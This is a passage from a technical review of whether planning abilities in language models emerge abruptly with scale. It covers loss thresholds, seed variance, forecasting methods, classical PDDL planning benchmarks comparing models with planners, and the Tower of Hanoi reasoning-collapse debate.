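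The same argument weakens what had been the best evidence on the other side, the LaMDA results that looked smooth once Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, because one value is otherwise implausibly low. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smaller models would only have been getting closer to the score for guessing, and the jump would remain.

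Scores climb gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss is below 2.2. The bend in the curve is probably real for MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, so a gain of even two percentage points would have been visible in the flat part. But the researchers scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the p^L explanation could still apply there.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. In two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, scores on easier benchmarks again followed loss, largely regardless of model size. Neither family could confirm the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published the necessary results for LLaMA. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives some independent support from small models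 that had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of every size learned it at about the same loss.

Loss predicts benchmark performance much less reliably across model families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared that ranking with the models' results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

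*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists strategic planning among the abilities for which researchers might one day find a loss threshold. To look for one, they would need saved checkpoints from models of several sizes trained on the same text, and a planning test with a known score for guessing. Some of those models would already have to be able to plan, since researchers can't locate a threshold that none of the models has reached. Reasoning models are harder to study this way because developers train them further after pre-training, which can improve their planning without changing the pre-training loss.

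### The same model trained many times

Every training run involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Researchers who study scale usually train one model of each size, so they see only one of many possible outcomes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to see how much the outcomes varied.

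In the main experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the network's width, and trained 200 models with different random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models getting most of the 40-digit sums right and others almost none. A counting task, with 250 seeds per size, gave a similar split.

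Exact match could have produced the two groups by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They took each answer's worst-token loss, which is the loss on the correct token that the model gave the lowest probability, and averaged it over all answers. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 99% in 39 places and 1% in the fortieth, it will almost certainly get the sum wrong. Its average loss per token is only 0.12, but its worst-token loss is 4.6. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, yet the addition models still formed two groups. In the counting task, the failing group was more spread out.

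An invented example shows how such a split can look like a jump. Suppose that a successful model scores 95% and an unsuccessful one 2%, and that the share of successful seeds rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Successful seeds | Average score over many seeds | Score of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 11% | probably 2% |
| Medium | 50% | 49% | 2% or 95%, equally likely |
| Large | 90% | 86% | probably 95% |

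A laboratory that trains one model per size has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from 2% to 95%. The jump is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one. Two laboratories using identical methods could therefore both report an emergent ability, but at different scales. Neither would have scored its models incorrectly, because each model either has the ability or lacks it.

Zhao and colleagues found one threshold that would remain even if they trained with more random seeds. In the smallest networks, no run succeeded at addition. The first highly successful runs appeared abruptly when the network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens). Most runs at that size still failed, so a laboratory that trained one model per size would probably have missed this threshold and reported a later one.

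Training a large model dozens of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each share of MMLU questions in the mixture. When the share was 5%, most models scored close to zero on MMLU. At a 10% share, they split into a group near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. When the share was above 20%, they all did about as well as guessing or better. The loss on the answers also split into two groups at the 10% share, while the loss on the training text varied smoothly around a single value. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had no group near zero at that share, but the researchers had trained it for five passes through the data instead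 of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

A score near zero on a four-option test is far below guessing, so the failing models were not giving valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether they could use the answer format. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives the jumps on MMLU generally. This could explain part of the threshold at a loss of 2.2, because a model that has not learned to answer by choosing an option will do badly on all three scores even if it has the relevant knowledge. It probably doesn't explain the whole threshold, because the same models' scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

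Their grammar experiment shows more clearly that models trained with different random seeds can learn different methods. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. For "The dog that can't swim can bark", the first rule gives "Can't the dog that swim can bark?" and the second gives the correct question, "Can the dog that can't swim bark?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

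For planning, the closest equivalent would be to train several copies of a large model and test them on plans longer than any in the training data. Worst-token loss would partly suit this test because a single wrong step can ruin a plan. But a trip can have many good itineraries, unlike a sum, which has one correct answer. A model that assigned a higher probability to a different valid plan would get a high loss on the reference plan, so researchers would have to score each step against every step that could still lead to the goal.

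### What changes inside a small model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University (2026) studied the role of seeds in ordinary language models. They used checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

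The researchers then looked for the cause in the attention heads. They took the checkpoint just before the jump and made its heads attend to the same tokens as the heads in the next checkpoint, but changed nothing else. Changing the 16 most influential heads in this way recovered most of the missing performance. Krakauer and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, in which a small set of internal variables accounts for the new behaviour. However, each task was a single prompt, and the researchers chose the 16 heads because changing them had the largest effect. They also report that slightly different prompts become solvable at slightly different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly.

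Claims of a phase transition in even smaller models are weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Over five seeds, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and several word statistics changed most sharply around epochs 230 to 250. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong regard their measures as continuous, but the measures depend on classifying each word as correct or incorrect. A word like "you" counts only if all three letters are right, so steady improvement per letter could produce the same curve, as it does for sums.

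### Forecasting the moment of change

Sudden changes may still be predictable if something inside the model changes first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". Earlier research had found that a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, forms first.

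Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in random seed, on an artificial language with many repetitions. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models formed the simpler head in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977), and the head typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the training up to induction. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

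To test whether the rule gave false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, either because their language had no repetitions or because they had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms for these models.

Howe pre-registered the main test, fixing the prediction and the standard for success before collecting the data. The prediction was that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It held for 10 of 10 new models with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. There were no false alarms. Howe recorded the predictions in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party, and no other group appears to have repeated the test.

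Further experiments found two problems with the rule. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, all ten models that could not acquire induction set off the alarm. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output removed these false alarms. The second problem was the fixed delay, since halving the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced it with a ratio, predicting that induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and this held for all five models in another pre-registered test. The new rule is less precise, giving a window of 1,250 steps for an alarm at step 5,000, compared with 300 under the first rule.

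Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. The method requires a known precursor, and nobody has found one for most of the abilities that worry developers. It also requires many runs to calibrate the timing, as well as runs in which the ability cannot develop, whereas a frontier laboratory usually has one run and no such comparison. Planning would be especially difficult because a researcher would first have to find an internal component that reliably forms before planning does, and then train models that cannot learn to plan, even though plans are common in the text that companies train on. A signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism would avoid the need to find a precursor. Howe tried one in another setting, where it initially gave 34,200 steps of warning but produced false alarms in its pre-registered test.

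Other forecasting methods work on larger models but predict something different. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to read the first 20% of a model's test results, together with its loss on individual tokens, and predict the rest. On 66 tasks and models of up to 12 billion parameters, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.6, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. These averages reveal little about jumps, because on a task where most models stay near chance, such as MMLU for the Pythia family, a forecast of no change would be nearly right every time. To show that the method can anticipate planning, the researchers would have to report its errors separately for models that start out failing and later succeed.

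The method of Patel and colleagues may be easier to adapt. They have a model read an expert's solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each token, giving more weight to the informative ones. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still recognise the crucial steps. A combination of such measures, fitted on some benchmarks and tested on others, ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. In a separate test, the approach roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in computation. Researchers could apply it to expert plans in the same way, but a model reading an expert's plan always has the correct earlier steps in front of it, while an agent has to continue from its own steps, including the wrong ones.

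## Classical planning problems, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Classical planning is a branch of AI research much older than language models. Its problems are specified so exactly that a program can check any plan, even when a problem has many good ones. Between GPT-3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, language models went from solving almost none of these problems to solving about as many as the best specialised software.

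### How a program checks a plan

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Suppose that a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to get to London. The initial state is the list of facts that hold at the start, and the goal is the fact that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. Researchers usually write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, the action of driving could look like this:

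```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?truck ?from)) (at ?truck ?to)))
```

The words with question marks are variables, which a plan replaces with the names of a truck and two cities. The truck can drive only if it is in the first city and the two cities are connected. Driving deletes the fact that the truck is in the first city and adds the fact that it is in the second.

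A plan is a sequence of such actions. To check it, researchers use a validator, usually a program called VAL, which starts from the initial state and applies the actions one at a time:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package in Paris | Truck and package are in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck is in Paris, cities are connected | Truck in London, package in truck |
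| Unload the package in London | Truck is in London, package is in truck | Truck in London, package in London |

All the preconditions hold and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. If the truck left before the package was loaded, VAL would reject the plan at the second step, because the truck would be in London and the package in Paris. A plan that ended after the drive would also fail, even though every action is possible. But VAL would accept a plan in which the truck drove to London, back to Paris and to London again before unloading. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires the shortest plan or the one with the lowest total action cost.

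This task has only six possible states, because the truck can be in two places and the package in three. A task with ten cities, three trucks and ten packages has about 138 trillion. Planners, the programs that search for plans, can't examine them all, so they estimate the distance to the goal to decide where to search first.

### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a collection of these problems to measure progress in language models. Its best-known set has 600 tasks from Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The tasks have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested several OpenAI models on them with one solved example in the prompt. GPT-3 solved 1%, GPT-3.5 solved 6% and GPT-4 solved 34%. Fine-tuning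 GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld tasks and their solutions raised its score only to about 20%. GPT-4 solved about 12% on average across several domains.

The researchers also renamed the actions and objects but kept the structure of the tasks. With misleading names, GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, and with random strings it fell to 2%. The new names don't affect a planner's performance, because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects.

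Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and the senior member of this group, concluded that the models were doing "approximate retrieval", reproducing something close to plans in their training text. In a post for Communications of the ACM, he compared the tests to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" An answer may have shown something about a candidate's reasoning when the question was new, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

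Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the position in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They distinguish knowing which actions exist from being able to put them in a sequence where no step interferes with another. A model that writes a sensible wedding plan has shown the knowledge, but readers easily credit it with the sequencing ability too, because nobody runs the plan through a validator. They also argue that a system that takes the same time to produce every token, however hard the problem, can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They propose having models suggest plans and external programs check them.

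OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The same group tested the preview version in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The model solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld tasks, but 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed 20 to 40 steps, mostly those with fewer than 28 steps. The researchers no longer treated all the models alike, describing the older ones as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner.

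### Harder tasks, without tools

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (November 2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The domains include Blocksworld, delivery by truck, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches and serving them to children with allergies.

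Each model got the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the answer. For comparison, the researchers also ran the classical planners LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with the name of every action, object and predicate (a word for a property or relation, such as "at") replaced by a random string.

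| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved more tasks than the planner in four domains and fewer in the other four. It solved 44 Childsnack tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 planetary rover tasks to the planner's 31. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. Someone who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

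The lead is also small compared with the likely variation between runs. When random names replaced ordinary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so the score in a single domain can probably change by several tasks by chance. The results support Corrêa and colleagues' claim that the best model is competitive with the planners, but not a firm ranking. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1, from 20 tasks to 205, is far too large to be due to chance.

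GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a task in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors, and several other plans exceed 200 steps. Corrêa and colleagues' largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and the longest Blocksworld plan found by LAMA, the baseline, has 1,194 steps. Later work sometimes mistakenly cites these two Blocksworld figures as achievements of the language models.

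Some long plans require little planning. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This works for any arrangement and takes at most four actions per block, so a 400-step plan made this way mainly shows that the model can follow a simple procedure for a long time without a mistake. Sokoban has no such general shortcut, since a box pushed into a corner can't come out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

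The models need far more computing power than the planners. A planner runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### What the renamed tasks test

The drive action from Paris to London might look like this after renaming:

```
(:action qz81
  :parameters   (?a ?b ?c)
  :precondition (and (xv3 ?a ?b) (mm7 ?b ?c))
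  :effect       (and (not (xv3 ?a ?b)) (xv3 ?a ?c)))
```

This text doesn't mention trucks or cities, so a model can't use what it knows about deliveries unless it works out that the problem is about them. Google lets users read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the model regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, the delivery domain and a tile-painting domain from their structure alone, but never the other four. Some of its success in the recognised domains may therefore come from remembered solutions.

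The scores by domain suggest that recognition did not help much. When the names changed, Gemini's total fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the other four (from 141 to 134). If the model had relied heavily on recognising the domain, it should have lost more in the domains it did not recognise. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty, and a model could exploit a familiar structure without naming it in its reasoning.

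Renaming reduced the number of tasks solved by a quarter for GPT-5, 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which a score based only on solved tasks does not reflect.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) used a stronger disguise in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Working at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, they turned Blocksworld tasks into problems about rewriting an abstract graph, which hides the towers themselves as well as the words for them. In one series of tasks, the number of blocks that the model had to find and stack rose in steps from 4 to 220. With the ordinary description, Gemini 3 Pro still found optimal plans for tasks with more than 100 of these blocks. With the graph description, it failed occasionally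 from around 90 and consistently after 150.

Bohnet and colleagues also claim that Gemini's valid plans are as short as possible. Their own figures don't fully support this, because in the same series the model solved about 58% of the tasks but only 21% optimally. In their comparison with the planner LAMA, LAMA stopped solving tasks at about 25 blocks. They gave it 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

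### The sceptics' position after these results

Corrêa and colleagues say that the new models overturn the conclusion that language models cannot plan. But their results agree with Kambhampati about the older kind of model. GPT-4.1, which has no special training for reasoning, solved none of the renamed tasks. The argument about constant time per token applies less well to a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because such a model can spend more time on a harder problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when the names changed.

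Kambhampati's group has accepted part of this. Their 2025 paper *Position* credits models trained to write long chains of thought with leading recent advances in planning. They point out that developers train these models on problems whose answers a verifier checks, and object to calling the intermediate text "thinking". In July 2026, Kambhampati gave an invited talk at a planning workshop, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. The group does not seem to have published a direct reply to Corrêa and colleagues.

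Their strongest remaining objection is that language models don't guarantee valid plans. If a planner runs out of time, the user knows that it has found no plan, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks fine. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. Corrêa and colleagues' score counts a wrong plan the same as no plan, so it can't show whether newer models have improved in this respect.

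### Whether the rise is a discontinuity

OpenAI's models went from 0 to 20 to 205 solved tasks, and from 0 to 0 to 152 on the renamed tasks. These results resemble the curves that Wei and colleagues called emergent, but their definition compares smaller models with larger ones, and the models here differ in much more than size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It released them less than four months apart in 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement between them to GPT-5's training for reasoning. OpenAI had released o1, which was also trained for reasoning, seven months before GPT-4.1. With o1 included, the number of solved tasks would probably have risen, fallen and risen again.

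*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) gives some independent evidence that reasoning training matters. Models must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Among open models without reasoning training, a test of general knowledge predicted success well. Models with such training did better than their knowledge predicted, and success rates at similar levels of knowledge differed by up to 20 percentage points. A more direct test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with the model DeepSeek trained it from. Both are public and have the same number of parameters, so any difference in performance would come from the training.

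Task difficulty also determines where the rise in scores appears. On PlanBench's small Blocksworld tasks, scores rose fairly steadily, from 1% for GPT-3 to 6% for GPT-3.5, 34% for GPT-4 and 98% for o1-preview. With misleading names, the same models scored 0%, 0%, 4% and 53%. On Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 scored zero and GPT-4.1 solved only 3 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks.

This can happen even if models improve steadily. Suppose the longest plan a model can produce doubles with each generation, from 4 steps to 8, 16, 32 and 64. Scores on a test whose tasks all need 5 to 8 steps would jump from 0% to 100% at the second generation, while scores on a test whose tasks all need 40 to 60 steps would stay at zero until the fifth. Researchers using the two tests would disagree about which model had learned to plan, although the rate of improvement never changed. Real tests mix plan lengths,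 which makes the jump more gradual, but a test with mostly hard tasks still hides early progress. GPT-3.5 solved none of 360 tasks, which only shows that its true success rate on tasks like these is probably below about 0.8%.

Results also depend on the set-up. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied agents that pass the problem to a planner, but they also tested models alone on four PlanBench domains. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, depending on the domain, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% in each. On Blocksworld with misleading names, GPT-5.4 scored 33%, less than o1-preview scored in 2024. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% over the four domains, against GPT-5.4's 28%. The set-up probably explains this reversal, for example how much the models reasoned before answering. The scoring may also have contributed,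 since La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer instead of using a validator.

### Several sizes of one family

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and models from three other series. The models answered 1,040 questions about parts of planning instead of writing whole plans. Some questions are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action changes. In the Paris example, a model would have to recognise that the truck can't unload a package it isn't carrying. Other questions are about all possible plans, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. In every plan for the Paris task, for instance, the package is in the truck at some point.

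As the models grew, they improved on the first kind of question, and writing out their reasoning helped further. On the second kind they hardly improved at all. Huang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which planning involves two abilities, and the probability of a correct answer is the product of two terms:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the first ability exceeds its difficulty by 2 and the second falls short by 2, the probability of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first ability by another 2 points increases this only to 12%. A family of models could therefore keep improving at one part of planning while its success rate on questions that need both abilities barely changed.

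The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence that the scores respond differently to size. On held-out answers, Huang and colleagues' two-ability model was right 86.1% of the time and a one-ability model 84.7%. They also compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows. Under the usual formula, their published values correspond to a sample size of 9. With a sample size of 11, the number of language models they tested, the one-ability model would have the better score.

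The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the flat scores could reflect a lasting limit, or scores could begin to rise in larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on whole tasks doesn't settle this, because a model that has learned a reliable procedure for Blocksworld may solve its problems without considering all possible plans. There seem to be no comparable results yet for the large commercial models released since mid-2026.

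*PlanBench-XL* (2026) reports both whole-task and partial scores for the same models, though it tests tool use instead of PDDL problems. Models have to find and combine the right tools from a very large collection. Task completion looks almost flat across Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, at 0%, 0.9% and 2.8%, while a measure of how precisely they explored the tools rose from 35% to 48% to 62%. But this partial score predicts poorly when models will complete whole tasks. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 19% of the tasks even though its exploration score, 60%, was slightly lower than that of the largest Qwen3 model.

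### Measures that could settle the question

For classical planning, the most useful partial measure would be the number of valid steps before the first error. VAL checks plans step by step, so researchers could calculate this from existing answers, and Corrêa and colleagues intend to publish their data. If the average rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the jump in solved tasks would largely be a result of pass/fail scoring. However, a plan can add valid steps without getting closer to the goal, for example by driving a truck back and forth between Paris and London, so researchers would also need a planner to calculate how far the last valid state is from the goal.

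Another option is to relax the rules, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. One way is to ignore the facts that actions delete, so that a truck that has driven from Paris to London still counts as being in Paris too. A plan to drive to London, load in Paris and unload in London would then pass, although the loading should come before the drive. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the models succeeded more often when the researchers removed such interactions between actions. This suggests that GPT-4 often chose suitable actions but failed to arrange them correctly, a partial ability that the ordinary score doesn't measure.

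To separate the effects of size and training, researchers would also have to test several sizes of one model family, with and without reasoning training, on tasks that start with two or three blocks and grow gradually. If small models with the training solved the easy tasks, and larger models solved steadily longer tasks, the jump between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would reflect a change in training and a hard set of tasks. The evidence that planning emerges with scale would be much stronger if every small model failed even with three blocks while larger models with the same training succeeded.

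## Tower of Hanoi: a collapse and the dispute over its cause

Emergence curves show an ability appearing as models get larger. When researchers instead keep the model fixed and make the task larger, an ability can seem to vanish. The best-known case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that some reasoning models solved almost every time with five disks and almost never with ten.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves for N disks. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

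A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without looking ahead by alternating two kinds of move. On every odd move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On every even move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A long solution can therefore come from repeating a simple rule without a mistake, as with the long Blocksworld plans that began by putting every block on the table.

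### The collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles: Blocks World, River Crossing, and Checker Jumping, which involves swapping two rows of checkers. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. For comparison, the researchers also ran Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart.

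Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and an answer passed only if all the moves were legal and the last one completed the puzzle. The answer did not have to be the shortest solution.

Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then dropped to about zero. Across the four puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small instances, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. The reasoning text also became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

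### Whether the answers were too long

The best-known objection, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared as a preprint within days. Lawsen is the only listed author, but he explains in a footnote that Claude Opus contributed enough to be first author and that the preprint server's rules forbid this. In the acknowledgements, he credits Claude with most of the writing.

Lawsen's main objection is that the test demanded answers too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the moves for 13. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed it out, and acknowledged that most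 models fail at far fewer disks than the token limit allows.

In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to cut long answers short, citing a Twitter user's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered the objection by reporting when models made their first wrong move. This error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that merely stopped early to save space would not have made a wrong move by then.

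Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length limits. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Length limits therefore explain little of the collapse at the sizes where it happened, though some longer answers may well have stopped early.

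Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The comment reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives no accuracy figures. Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a strong statistical test.

Having a model write a program that solves the puzzle would not test whether the model can carry out the procedure itself, even with thousands of trials. The program is a standard programming exercise, and it is a few lines long whether the puzzle has three disks or fifteen. Writing it shows that the model knows the procedure, and it is the better answer for someone who just wants the puzzle solved. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools for a similar reason, comparing them to the use of software in an exam on integration by hand.

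### How small errors add up

A model with the correct procedure can still fail by getting an occasional move wrong. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, the p^L formula used for long sums gives it a 0.99^255, or about 8%, chance of making 255 moves without an error. The table compares it with a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
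|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, so a model can go from solving half the puzzles to almost none within three disks, even though its reliability on each move stays the same. The same effect produces an emergence curve when researchers compare models on a fixed number of disks. On eight disks, success jumps from 8% with the weaker model to 77% with the stronger one.

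Compounding would also explain why the first error comes so early in long solutions. If every move has the same chance of error, the first error comes after about the same number of moves on average, however long the full solution is. The data on first errors are therefore good evidence against token limits as the cause, but not against compounding.

Shojaee and colleagues considered one version of this explanation, that the errors come from sampling. Models normally choose each token partly at random, according to its probability, but at "temperature zero" they always take the most likely token. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18% of its attempts at eight disks and failed at nine. This is good evidence that random choice is not the main cause, but errors can still compound at temperature zero because the most likely token can be wrong.

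But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. If the first error typically comes around move 45, accuracy is about 98% per move, and a model would solve only about half of five-disk puzzles. Claude solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Accuracy per move therefore probably falls as the puzzle or the answer gets longer.

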